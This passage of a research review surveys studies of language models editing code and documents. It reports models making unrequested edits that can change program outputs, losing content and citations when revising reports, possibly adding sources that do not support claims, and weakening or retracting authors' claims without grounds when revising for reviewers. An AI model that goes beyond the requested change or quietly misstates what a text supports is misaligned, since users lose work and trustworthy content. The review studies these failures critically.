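Across the 50 settings tested, the models that passed most often also tended to edit least, although Zhu and colleagues stress that a good pass rate can hide large edits. With the plain request, all 17 settings with a pass rate of at least 85% had an excess below 0.15, and all seven with a pass rate below 75% had an excess above 0.26. One likely reason is that a rewrite gives a model more chances to break something the tests check.

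### Asking the model to keep the original code

The plain request ended with "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." The other version added an instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible. This instruction reduced excess distance in all 50 settings and raised the pass rate in 40 of them. The average gain in pass rate was 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 1.49 to 3.05). Even with the instruction, GPT-5.5 had more than twice the excess distance that Opus 4.7 had without it.

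Firmer instructions reduced the excess further. Qwen3-14B's excess was 0.123 with the plain request and 0.074 with the added clause. It fell to 0.035 when the prompt asked for the smallest possible patch and to 0.024 with a limit of three edited lines, while the pass rate stayed at around 80%. A three-line limit suits bugs that never need more than two lines, but it could prevent the repair of a larger fault.

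Training can also make models edit less by default. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in several ways and tested it on familiar and new types of bug. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates the smallest repairs, gave a pass rate of 93.2% on familiar types but only 45.8% on new ones. The model had apparently learned to undo particular kinds of planted bug. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded working repairs and penalised unneeded edits, gave pass rates of 80.2% on familiar types and 78.2% on new ones, with an excess of 0.050 on the new types. Supervised fine-tuning also cut the model's score on a general coding test from 32.6% to 17.7%, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged.

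### Reasoning, model size and type of bug

Extended reasoning had mixed effects. On bugs that a model fixed correctly both with and without reasoning, reasoning slightly reduced excess editing for most models given the plain request, but slightly increased it for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 added considerably more branching and nesting when it reasoned. When asked to keep the original code, Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made smaller, simpler edits with reasoning, while DeepSeek V3.2 made larger, more complex ones.

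Larger models didn't reliably make fewer unnecessary changes either. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, which ranges from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, pass rates generally rose with size, but excess distance did not fall steadily. It rose from 0.108 to 0.127 between the two largest models.

Among the bug types, errors in slice bounds, which set where a selected part of a list starts and ends, led to the most excess rewriting, at 0.353. Models repaired 87.4% of these errors, the highest rate of any type compared, so difficulty doesn't explain the rewriting. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a small indexing error can look like a sign of a wider problem, such as a missing check on the input. The exact figure for slices may be unreliable, because only three of the 400 original tasks contain this bug and the larger set used for this analysis includes some duplicates.

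### What the models add

To find out what the extra code did, the researchers had GPT-5.5 label 530 passing repairs whose excess was at least 0.5. The repairs came from five models, and one repair could have several labels.

| What the model did | Share of repairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Added broad checks or fallbacks | 64.2% | Added handling for several input formats when one condition needed correcting |
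| Computed the result in a new way | 63.2% | Replaced a simple count of fruit with dictionaries and loops |
| Changed outputs or side effects | 34.7% | Saved processor readings as one JSON array instead of one record per line |
| Added features | 23.6% | Added average lines, a legend and a grid to a plot |
| Added backup data or resources | 3.2% | Built in a list of common words to ignore |

The changed outputs are the most worrying group. The extra edit could break another program that reads the processor data line by line, even though the repair passed every test. This label is also the least certain, because five models that independently labelled a sample agreed only moderately on it (kappa 0.40).

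GPT-5.5 wrote 213 of the 530 repairs, about twice the share expected if all five models over-edited equally. When its repairs are excluded, the share with broad checks falls to 53.0% and the share that compute the result in a new way rises to 69.7%.

The earlier audit of high-excess repairs suggests that most of this extra code was unnecessary, since 82.3% of the repairs with a clear verdict contained unneeded edits (95% confidence interval 73.5% to 88.6%). A high excess score is therefore good evidence of a model's general habits, but using it to judge individual repairs would wrongly fault roughly one in six.

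### Other ways to measure unnecessary code

An older measure, ExcessCode, is the share of changed lines that a task's tests never run, so it doesn't require a known smallest repair. Cassano, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Can It Edit?*, where they tested models on CanItEdit, a set of 105 handwritten Python editing tasks. Bug fixes generally produced little excess code, and requests to meet new requirements tended to produce the most. Larger models tended to have lower ExcessCode scores.

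ExcessCode misses much of what Zhu and colleagues measure, because it counts an unnecessary line as excess only if the tests skip it. A check on a function's inputs usually runs whenever the function does, so many of GPT-5.4's 60 lines would probably have counted as necessary. The scores were also imprecise. *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique* (2025) reported 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Pro with detailed instructions, compared with 0.15 for GPT-4 in the original study, but the standard errors are too large to conclude that the newer model was worse.

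Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, returned to planted bugs. Their benchmark, PDB, uses two scores:

precision = edited lines that the repairs needed / all edited lines

recall = planted bugs repaired / all planted bugs

Suppose a program has two one-line bugs. A model that fixes both but edits ten lines has 100% recall and 20% precision. A model that edits only one of the faulty lines and fixes it has 50% recall and 100% precision. To score each bug separately, the researchers insert the model's edit for that bug into an otherwise correct program and run the tests. They allow one or two extra lines per bug if the model's repair needs them.

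The larger of two test sets has 5,751 programs with one to four single-line bugs each. The other has 484 programs with bugs that span several lines, including some in files of up to 1,222 lines. Models were told to make minimal edits. The results below are for the smaller set.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 85.6% | 85.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.8% | 83.4% | 75.8% |
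| GPT-5.5 | 60.9% | 83.0% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 37.1% | 59.1% | 68.6% |

GPT-5.5 again edited less precisely than Opus 4.7, but this time it passed more often. So the link between small edits and correctness in Zhu and colleagues' results doesn't always hold.

GPT-5.1-Codex's average recall is lower than its pass rate, which shouldn't happen because a program should pass only if every bug is gone. This happens because the scoring method can't always divide a rewrite into separate fixes. When the researchers inspected passing programs with imperfect recall, they found that 70% were correct but contained fixes the method had missed because of over-editing or restructuring. Recall therefore understates the number of bugs fixed by the models that rewrite the most.

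Chai and colleagues also found that precision fell for every model they compared when the instruction to make minimal edits was removed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 percentage points, and GPT-5.1-Codex's fell below 20%.

Models that could see the tests and error messages and try up to three times fixed more bugs, but their edits did not become more precise. Even Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached only about 50% precision. Some of the unnecessary edits were harmful. Among failed programs that contained some correct edits, 39.2% had every planted bug fixed but also had new errors.

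### When a larger edit may be wanted

The plain request in Zhu and colleagues' experiment was to "fix and complete" the function, and the accompanying instructions told the model to work out the requirements from the function's documentation. Large edits were not forbidden, and adding missing input checks could reasonably count as completing the function. The results for the plain request therefore show what models do when the scope is open, not whether they disobey. The request to keep the original code tests obedience better, although it also included completing the function, and average excess under that request was still 0.131.

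Extra checks can also be useful. Five tests cover only a few of the inputs a function may receive, and someone who wrote the function in a hurry may be glad of the protection. In an established program, though, the same checks may duplicate work done elsewhere, and a fallback can hide an error that should stop the program. A model can serve both kinds of user by making the small repair and mentioning other weaknesses in its message.

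Insisting on small edits may also reduce correctness on harder tasks. *IaC-Guard-V* (2026) tested repairs to Terraform files, which configure computing infrastructure. Prompts that required a structured answer produced the smallest patches but scored only 32% to 42% on the paper's measure of correctness. A method that let models retry after failed checks scored 68% to 92% with somewhat larger patches. The paper sensibly puts correctness ahead of patch size, but the retries could explain the difference in scores even if small edits did no harm.

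Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Refine After Generation*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 shorten patches from four repair systems, and each system lost between 29 and 44 solved tasks. A smaller model that they trained for the job cut the patches from an average of 242% more changed lines than the developers' patches to 4% more, and in almost every case the systems solved at least as many tasks as before. Patches can therefore be shortened without making them worse, but a model given a general instruction to shorten them can remove code that the fix needs.

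### From short functions to large projects

Few additions are legitimate when fixing a ten-line function, but a good fix in a large project may also need a new test, a documentation update or changes to other files. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) studied 7,660 successful patches from 18 models, including newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Most of the patches were for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks based on real issues in Python projects.

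On those tasks, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer who originally fixed the issue. The over-editing was less severe than this ratio suggests, because 61% of the extra edits were to tests and 13% were to documentation. The added tests had some value, catching 68.1% of the new bugs that the researchers planted in the patched code, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files. On DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks that mostly add features, 58% of the extra edits were to code.

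To find out which code was necessary, Goel and colleagues undid each block of changes separately and reran the task's tests. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of an agent's code blocks were unnecessary, slightly less than the 14% for developers. The gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models was also much smaller than in the planted-bug studies: 92.4% of code blocks were necessary for GPT-5.6 Sol and 91.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, both released soon after the models in those studies. The tasks, the measure and the models all differ, so it isn't clear which of them explains the smaller gap.

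"Unneeded" here means only that the tests still pass without the block, so the researchers also checked how the program behaved with and without it. For 35% of the agents' apparently unneeded blocks, the developer's patch produced the same behaviour, which suggests the change belonged in the fix. Another 45% changed the program's behaviour in ways the developer's patch did not.

Counting the first group as needed reverses the overall comparison, so that 92.5% of agents' blocks and 97.0% of developers' count as needed. The method partly causes this reversal because it uses the developer's patch as the standard, so almost any block in that patch that affects behaviour counts as needed. No human reviewers have yet judged which blocks they would remove.

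There is less evidence that instructions to keep edits small work in large projects. Among the 28 repair systems that Luo and colleagues compared, those with an explicit instruction to do so changed 209% more lines than developers on average, and those without one changed 191% more. This doesn't contradict the experiments with short functions, because the systems differed in many other ways. Some designers may also have added the instruction because their system was already editing too much. A proper test would run the same system with and without the instruction.

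### A bug report is a thin critique

A reviewer's comment usually contains more information than the models received in the main study. Zhu and colleagues asked the models what was wrong with the function but did not identify the fault. A model that hasn't pinpointed a bug may rewrite a whole passage to make sure the fix covers it. Telling Qwen3-14B to locate the bug before fixing it reduced its excess from 0.123 to 0.050, which fits this explanation. A comment that named the faulty line might reduce rewriting further.

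Evidence from larger programs is less encouraging. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) gave repair agents an explanation of how each bug arose. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of one agent's patches that solved the problem rose from 61% to 78%. But on bugs that agents solved both with and without the diagnosis, the median patch size differed by at most two lines. The diagnosis seems to have helped agents find a working fix, but not a smaller one. A direct test would plant one bug and vary the comment from "this is broken" to the exact correction, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues did with comments on wrong answers.

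A bug report can also be out of date. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) includes issues that are already resolved, for which the smallest repair is no change, and measures how often agents leave the code unchanged.

These methods are harder to apply to prose. An essay has no tests to confirm that it still works after a revision. Researchers can plant an error, such as a wrong number or a reversed cause, so that they know the repair. But many critiques ask for a clearer explanation or a stronger argument, and in those cases there is no earlier correct version to restore.

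## Content lost and errors added in reports and long documents

Chen and colleagues used checklists to measure what long reports gained and lost when research agents revised them. They tested five agents: OpenAI's deep research agent (the version based on o4-mini), Perplexity's Sonar, LangChain's Open Deep Research, and two agents built on open models, Tongyi and DR Tulu. The agents wrote reports on 266 questions and revised them after three kinds of feedback, each tested separately:

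- Content feedback asked for one thing that the draft lacked. The researchers picked an unmet checklist requirement at random, and a model turned it into a request in everyday language.
- Format feedback asked for a change in presentation, such as a glossary or bold type for key terms.
- Self-reflection feedback only told the agent to reflect on its report and revise it.

### Requests carried out and content lost

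The agents carried out about 92% of the content requests and 93% of the format requests. But after content feedback, they also did worse on an average of 31% of the requirements that the draft had already met at least in part. After format feedback, the average was 21%.

| Agent | Content requests carried out | Break rate, content | Format requests carried out | Break rate, format | Break rate, self-reflection | Mean of the three break rates |
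|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 93.6% | 29.7% | 98.5% | 14.8% | 14.9% | 19.8% |
| Sonar | 92.6% | 34.3% | 85.5% | 27.8% | 20.5% | 27.5% |
| LangChain | 93.0% | 38.6% | 91.1% | 23.9% | 8.5% | 23.7% |
| Tongyi | 90.2% | 31.5% | 94.3% | 23.2% | 9.9% | 21.5% |
| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% | 94.9% | 14.0% | 11.4% | 16.3% |

The range in the abstract is lower, at 16% to 27% (16% to 28% in a later version). The abstract probably averages each agent's break rate over all three kinds of feedback, which gives a range of 16.3% to 27.5%. Self-reflection, in the last column, lowers every agent's average.

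Losses on this scale can outweigh the requested improvement. Suppose a checklist has 15 equally important requirements and the draft fully meets nine, for a coverage score of 60%. If an agent is asked to meet one more and succeeds 92% of the time, it gains 0.92 of a requirement on average. A 31% break rate affects 2.8 of the original nine, so the draft loses 1.4 requirements if each drops to half marks and 2.8 if each disappears. Coverage then falls by about 3 to 12 points. The real results were similar. After content feedback, coverage fell by 1 to 12 points for every agent except DR Tulu, which had the lowest break rate and kept roughly the same coverage.

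Coverage fell for all five agents even when the feedback was only about format. Two of the researchers checked 50 of these requests and agreed that none called for a change of content. In one case, the user asked for more varied sentence lengths in an article about the software company Palantir. The rewritten passage has shorter sentences, but it no longer mentions Foundry, the company's platform for business customers, or that early revenue came mainly from government contracts. It also adds details that nobody requested, such as the claim that Palantir's software linked travel logs and financial records.

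Self-reflection caused the least damage, which Chen and colleagues suggest is because specific requests prompt more aggressive edits. Another possible reason, for LangChain's agent, is that it mainly added text and so removed little. Its reports gained about 11 claims on average after self-reflection, compared with two after content feedback. But the other agents' reports did not grow after self-reflection, so this can't be the general explanation.

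The break rates also don't show whether the agents were actually revising their reports. Researchers could test this by having each agent write a second report without seeing its first. If the second report missed about 30% of what the first had covered, the agent would effectively be starting over each time it received feedback.

### Claims that lose their sources

Revisions also weakened citation support for claims. OpenAI's agent made an average of 64 claims per first draft, and its cited sources supported about 21 of them. After content feedback, the number of claims fell by 13%, but the number of supported claims by 45%. LangChain's agent added claims after self-reflection without adding much support for them. DR Tulu's citations held up best. The researchers left Tongyi out of this analysis because its developers had not trained it to cite.

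Sonar had the most extreme results. After self-reflection, 68% of its reports had no citations, and after format feedback, 21% had none. The claims in those reports may still be true, but readers can no longer use citations to check them.

Revisions could drop citations even when the request had nothing to do with them. A user asked for more about the creative abilities of the AI model DeepSeek R1 in a report that listed 34 sources and cited them in the text. The revision listed only 20, and its opening section no longer had any citation markers. Someone who checked only for the new material would probably not notice.

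### Earlier fixes that disappear

Chen and colleagues then gave the agents three rounds of content feedback on reports for 75 of the questions. In each round, the agents still carried out about 90% of the latest requests. To see whether the fixes lasted, the researchers also measured what share of all requests so far each version satisfied. For Sonar, this share fell from 90% after the first revision to 66% after the third, although the earlier feedback was still in the conversation.

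The 66% includes the latest request, so it overstates how many of the older fixes survived. If Sonar satisfied 90% of the latest requests, it satisfied only about 54% of the two earlier ones, since (90 + 54 + 54) / 3 = 66. The first fix had been through two later revisions and the second through one. Losing about 30% of fixes in each revision would produce this result, and that rate is close to Sonar's general break rate of 34%. The agent apparently gave no more protection to text that a user had specifically requested than to the rest of the report.

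By the final version, the agents' coverage was 9 to 26 points below what they would have reached by carrying out every request and breaking nothing. OpenAI's agent had the smallest gap and Sonar the largest. Break rates for OpenAI, LangChain and DR Tulu fell over the rounds, from an average of 33% to 21%, but Sonar and Tongyi showed no such improvement.

### Why naming more faults led to fewer breaks

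When the feedback named several missing requirements instead of one, break rates fell and the agents still carried out most of the requests. Zhong and colleagues found the opposite in programming, where each added style request made the code more likely to stop working. But a limit on line length affects a whole program, while a missing topic can often be added in a new paragraph.

Chen and colleagues conclude that agents make less disruptive edits when they have more to fix. Part of the drop in the break rate may come from how it is measured, because the rate includes requirements that the draft partly met, and the feedback can name those too. Suppose a draft at least partly meets ten requirements, and the agent breaks 30% of those the feedback doesn't mention and none of those it does. The break rate is 27% if the feedback names one of the ten and 18% if it names four, although the agent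 treats unmentioned content the same way in both cases. Measuring breaks only among unmentioned requirements would remove this effect.

### Planning the edits or handing them to another model

The researchers tried two remedies on the same 75 questions. In one, GPT-4.1 turned the feedback into a step-by-step edit plan, with an instruction to follow only those steps and not to rewrite the whole report. In the other, a separate model, Qwen3-30B, revised the report in place of the research agent and could search the web up to ten times. The results below are for content feedback, and the last two columns give the change from the first draft in percentage points.

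| Agent and remedy | Break rate | Coverage | Cited claims that sources support |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, no remedy | 29.6% | −3.7 | −22.2 |
| OpenAI, edit plan | 16.1% | +2.2 | −26.3 |
| OpenAI, separate reviser | 10.7% | +5.1 | −30.4 |
| DR Tulu, no remedy | 25.6% | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| DR Tulu, edit plan | 14.1% | +3.4 | +1.3 |
| DR Tulu, separate reviser | 9.5% | +5.8 | −8.4 |

Both remedies prevented much of the loss of content, and the reviser worked better than the plan, even though it was a fairly small general-purpose model. Research agents learn to search and compose long reports, which may prepare them poorly for making small changes to an existing one. The remedies helped much less with format feedback. OpenAI's break rate fell from 19.1% to 14.5% with the plan and to 16.8% with the reviser, and DR Tulu's barely changed.

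With the reviser, OpenAI's reports kept more of their content, but only 44% of the cited claims had support, down from 75% in the drafts. The averages also suggest that a larger share of claims carried a citation than before, so the reviser may have added sources that did not support the claims, which is harder for a reader to spot than a missing citation.

All of these agents date from 2025. The researchers also tested OpenAI's stronger o3 version on ten questions, and it broke 19.1% of requirements after content feedback. Ten questions are too few to measure the improvement, but the stronger version still lost content.

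### Twenty edits to one document

DELEGATE-52, the round-trip benchmark from Laban and colleagues, measures damage over a longer series of changes. It gives models editing instructions rather than critiques, so the results show only how much of a document models damage while doing other work.

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, mostly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long. The models also received related files they did not need. Each model made 20 edits in ten round trips, and the researchers compared the document with the original after each trip.

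| Model | Similarity after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with at least one large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96% |

The top three models lost an average of 25% of the content, and the average loss across all 19 models was half. A short test would not have shown much of this. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20.

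Most documents deteriorated through occasional large losses, not the steady wear that the averages suggest. The table defines a large loss as a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip, and such losses account for at least 80% of the damage for every model. The other round trips often did almost no damage, so a user who found the first few edits accurate would have little warning of the one that ruined the file. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while stronger ones mostly altered it, so a stronger model's document can be the right length and still be wrong.

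Damage grew with document size. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 preserved 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens but only 60% of those of about 10,000. Removing unneeded files raised GPT 5.4's main score from 71.5% to 77.8%. Edits that reorganised a whole document, such as splitting or merging files, were harder than local ones. Python code was the main exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly.

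Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published a month after the paper, describes the benchmark as a stress test. It notes that commercial systems can add checks between steps and that people often review the work as it proceeds. This is a fair caveat to the 25% figure, which applies to 20 unchecked edits, but the figure is still relevant to users whose systems lack those checks.

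### Newer systems and office files

The models tested in DELEGATE-52 are no longer the strongest, and scores on the benchmark rose quickly, from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT 5.4, released 16 months later. The closest evidence on a later system comes from *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026), which tested agents on requests to edit spreadsheets, presentations and documents. A program checked both the requested changes and the content that should have stayed the same.

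OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, made the requested change in all 50 easy tasks, but only 42 of the files passed every check. In the other eight, all spreadsheets, a hidden worksheet had become visible. In the medium tasks, Codex made all the requested changes in 49 of 70 outputs, but five of those 49 failed because of damage elsewhere. Targeted edits by a newer system can still have side effects, though exposing a hidden worksheet is much less serious than losing a section.

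No system passed any of the 50 hard tasks, each of which required consistent changes across a spreadsheet, a presentation and a document. That result is hard to interpret because a single failed check means failing the whole task, and the program may reject acceptable wording. No human reviewers have judged the outputs. Some of the errors are clearly serious, however. Another agent, WorkBuddy, changed a payment deadline as requested but dropped the condition that the invoice be compliant. It also replaced a formula for an average with its value that day, which would be wrong as soon as the data changed.

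### Does rewriting the whole text cause the damage?

A chatbot asked to change one sentence usually writes the entire text again, and it may drop or alter something in any sentence it reproduces. Choi and colleagues propose that this is why models lose correct content and ignore corrections. In their alternative, in-place feedback, the user corrects the model's answer directly and the model continues from the corrected text.

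One study tested in-place feedback on three small open models (4 to 8 billion parameters), using mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. GPT-5 mini, acting as the user, found the earliest serious error and replaced that sentence, and a program deleted everything after it. The tested model then rewrote the rest of the answer. For comparison, the models also received corrections as ordinary messages. Over ten rounds, in-place feedback gave higher accuracy for every model and question set. On GPQA, Gemma 3 4B reached 53%, almost twice its accuracy with ordinary messages. In-place feedback also used 79% fewer tokens.

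Rewriting may not have caused the gains, because the method changed several things at once. The correction was already in the text, so the model could not ignore or misapply it, and the faulty reasoning was gone, so the model could not copy it the way Gumaan's small agents copied their failed calls. Deleting what follows an error makes sense in a calculation, where later steps depend on earlier ones, but in a report it would remove sections unrelated to the correction.

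Logic puzzles were a closer test of preservation, because the researchers kept later steps that did not depend on the error. In the early rounds, when the feedback corrected only some of the errors, in-place feedback preserved slightly fewer correct answers than ordinary messages did. If rewriting were the main cause of lost content, in-place feedback should have protected correct answers in these rounds too. Choi and colleagues suggest that uncorrected mistakes in the retained text misled the model. When the feedback corrected every error, in-place feedback usually preserved more correct answers than ordinary messages.

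Results from Laban and colleagues seem to contradict the explanation more directly. The researchers gave four GPT models tools to read and write files and run code, which should have let the models change one part of a document and leave the rest alone. After 20 edits, all four scored lower than they did without tools, by about 6 points on average.

| Model | Similarity without tools | With tools | Edits made only by running code |
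|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 71.5% | 68.3% | 45% |
| GPT 5.2 | 66.1% | 63.4% | 39% |
| GPT 5.1 | 60.5% | 52.1% | 15% |
| GPT 4.1 | 49.5% | 40.4% | 10% |

But even with tools, the models often wrote out files themselves instead of using code to change them, so much of the rewriting continued. They also had to read two to five times as much text, which can reduce accuracy. Having tools did the least harm to the two models that used code most, but these were also the two strongest. Many of the tasks required reorganising the document, which left little text that a model could keep unchanged.

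The remedies for research agents offer better evidence that rewriting doesn't explain all the damage. With the edit plan, OpenAI's agent still had to output a complete revised report, yet its break rate fell by almost half. Rewriting makes damage possible, but the amount also depends on the model and its instructions.

### Editing only the part that needs changing

*Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (Davineni, 2026) compared ways of making a single known change to a configuration file, such as giving one setting a new value. Two models each attempted 83 such changes five times. When they rewrote the whole file, Gemini 3.7 Flash got 2.4% right and Claude Sonnet 5 got 97.6%. A capable model can therefore reproduce a long file almost perfectly, at least when the request is this precise. But if each edit had an independent 2.4% chance of error, a series of 20 edits would contain at least one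 error 38% of the time.

Asking Sonnet for only the changed lines did not solve the problem. The usual format for this, a diff, gives the old lines, the new lines and their position. Sonnet often got the position wrong, and a strict program rejected nearly all of its diffs. A more tolerant program applied 96% of them, but 14% of those went in the wrong place or damaged a neighbouring line, without any warning. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026), a study of code editing, offers a likely reason. It describes the fragments in ordinary diffs as unnatural for language models, which learn mostly from complete text.

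Davineni's alternative was a program that took a setting's name and new value and changed only that setting's value. It was right every time, but the experiment gave it the correct instructions, so the 100% doesn't include mistakes a model might make in choosing the setting. About 80 of the 83 changes were also in one file. The method suits a critic's request to change "10%" to "25%" better than a request for a clearer argument.

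*PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) gave the model Qwen3.7-plus short scientific manuscripts with numbered lines and a one-line note describing a fault. The model had to replace a range of at most 40 lines. It produced a usable edit in 75% of 192 attempts. Of the usable edits, 94% fixed the fault and 94% left an unrelated sentence about the number of layers in a neural network intact, so restricting the edit did not prevent all collateral change. In most of the unusable edits, the model tried to delete a line by leaving it blank, which the format did not allow. Telling the model how to handle such lines made every edit usable and raised the share of all attempts that fixed the fault from about 70% to 85%. Yang's comparison with rewriting whole sections is not informative, because a script made those rewrites and always changed the number of layers.

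Editing tools can also introduce faults. A Word document is a compressed package of linked files. In *WordInferBench* (2026), some agents unpacked the document and edited the text correctly, but broke the links when they repacked it. Word could then fail to open the document or silently discard the change. *DocOps* (2026) similarly describes agents that completed a local edit but destroyed formulas, styles or bookmarks.

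### An experiment that would separate the causes

The findings on in-place feedback and on file tools could both be right. Leaving text untouched may protect it when a request is local, but file tools may give little protection when the request affects the whole document or the model uses them to write out all the text again.

Testing this would require revising the same reports with the same critiques and model in two ways. In one, the model would return the full text. In the other, it would return only replacement passages, which a program would insert at exact locations. The critiques should include local requests, such as correcting a date, and broad ones, such as reorganising the argument. If rewriting the full text is the main cause of lost content and added errors, using replacement passages should prevent most of the damage from local requests but much less of the damage from broad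 ones.

A third group would return the full text, and a program would then restore every passage that the critique gave no reason to change. The group's adherence score should stay the same if the unrequested changes were unnecessary. If restoring the old passages made the report contradict itself, some of those changes were needed, for example to correct the same date in a later section.

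## Claims weakened when a model revises for reviewers

A model can also answer criticism by backing away from what the author said. It might revise the trial summary like this:

> In a trial of 200 patients followed for 12 months, relapse fell from 40% to 30%, although these results alone do not establish that the drug was responsible. Side effects were mild.

This version addresses every valid point in the critique, keeps every number and differs from the sound revision by only 16 words. But it withdraws the main finding, that the drug reduced relapse, even though neither the critique nor the trial report contained a reason to doubt it. Edit distance can't distinguish this change from harmless rewording.

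Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, call a change defensive if it narrows or casts doubt on an author's claim without support in the material the model received. They took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that first appeared before ChatGPT, so no chatbot had helped write them. Twelve models received each paragraph with nothing else from the paper, along with a sentence saying where the paragraph belonged and a request to revise it so that it would hold up under peer review.

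### Counting qualifications and tracking claims

The first measure is the number of ungrounded qualifications per 100 words. These are sentences about what the results do not show, sentences that add a doubt that isn't in the original, and sentences that limit a claim to "the evaluated settings" without naming them.

The second measure tracks whether the revision weakens each of the authors' 482 claims. A claim counts as softened if the revision makes it more tentative or confines it to the tested settings. It counts as retracted only if the revision denies the claim as the authors made it. In one case, the authors wrote that their results implied their method was general, and GPT-6 Astra wrote that the findings "do not establish general applicability".

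| Text | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' originals | 0.04 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.02 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.29 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.31 | 27% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.94 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.10 | 15% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.05 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.05 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.23 | 17% | 1.0% |

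Newer GPT versions generally softened more claims than older ones, but only Astra withdrew more than a few. It withdrew at least one claim in about 40% of the paragraphs that analysed results.

The model DeepSeek-V4-Flash did all of this coding. It flagged 97% of the ungrounded qualifications the researchers had planted as a test, and wrongly flagged 6% of the planted claims and genuine limitations. A second model agreed with it fairly well on which sentences were ungrounded (kappa 0.66). Agreement on which claims a revision had retracted was less consistent, with a kappa of 0.35 for one alternative coder and 0.71 for another. Both alternatives also found the most retractions in Astra's revisions, so Astra's top rank is more certain than the exact figure of 7.9%.

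### Which requests trigger the retreat

The researchers then varied the request in nine ways. The table gives the results for Astra.

| Request | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Polish the paragraph | 9% | 0.2% |
| Polish it for an internal report | 7% | 0.2% |
| Polish it for a top conference | 11% | 0.0% |
| Maximise the chance of acceptance | 20% | 0.8% |
| Make it hold up under peer review | 33% | 6.0% |
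| The same, with a warning that reviewers are harsh | 33% | 5.8% |
| Address the concerns a reviewer is likely to raise | 33% | 9.5% |
| Make it scientifically accurate | 31% | 6.6% |
| State each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants | 31% | 3.1% |

The three polishing requests differ only in where the text will go, and the destination hardly mattered. None of them led to more ungrounded qualifications than the authors' originals contained. The request that mentioned a reviewer's concerns produced the most qualifications. Asking the model to help get the text accepted, which raises the stakes without mentioning criticism, had a much weaker effect.

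The last two requests ask for a check of the claims without mentioning review. When asked only about accuracy, Astra added about 80% as many ungrounded qualifications as it did for peer review, and it retracted claims about as often. So Astra weakens claims even without expecting a reviewer, although naming the reviewer's concerns adds to the effect. Claude Opus 5.5 showed a milder pattern, softening 3% to 7% of claims when polishing and 12% to 15% when the request mentioned reviewers or acceptance.

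### Acting on a written review

In the part of the study closest to ordinary critique-guided revision, each model wrote a peer review of the paragraph, revised the paragraph to address it, and repeated this twice on its own output. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol retracted 11% and 18% of claims in the first round, after retracting almost none in the first experiment. When models only polished the paragraph three times, they retracted almost no claims.

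| Model | Retracted, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Highest rate in polish-only rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.8% | 14.5% | 10.2% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.3% | 24.3% | 19.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.3% | 21.4% | 17.4% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.2% | 2.5% | 4.6% | 0.6% |

Although Astra's rate fell, the share of the authors' claims that had disappeared from the text rose from 8% to 30%, so the share either retracted or missing grew from 33% to 47%. Caution explained only some of the missing claims. The researchers read 12 of them, from several models, and found that a disclaimer had replaced about a third, while about half were lost when the model rewrote the paragraph as definitions and statements of scope. The revised paragraphs also grew to two or three times their original length.

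Liao and colleagues describe GPT models as retracting claims "under the same review" that Claude handled without doing so. But each model wrote its own reviews, so GPT's may have been harsher. Giving every model the same reviews would help show whether GPT models retract more because of harsher reviews or because they are quicker to retract when criticized. The instructions also ruled out new experiments, results and citations, so the models had few ways to address a complaint about weak evidence except to claim less. A human author could add an experiment or tell the reviewer that the complaint was wrong.

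Models sometimes have better grounds for weakening their claims after review. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes research agents whose reviewer reran the work behind each first draft before commenting. The agents adopted 29 of the reviewer's 40 findings and partly adopted the other 11. One agent restated its main result as an improvement that "was not established". Nobody reviewed the final versions, so it's unclear whether the agents weakened their claims too much.

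### Correction or defensiveness?

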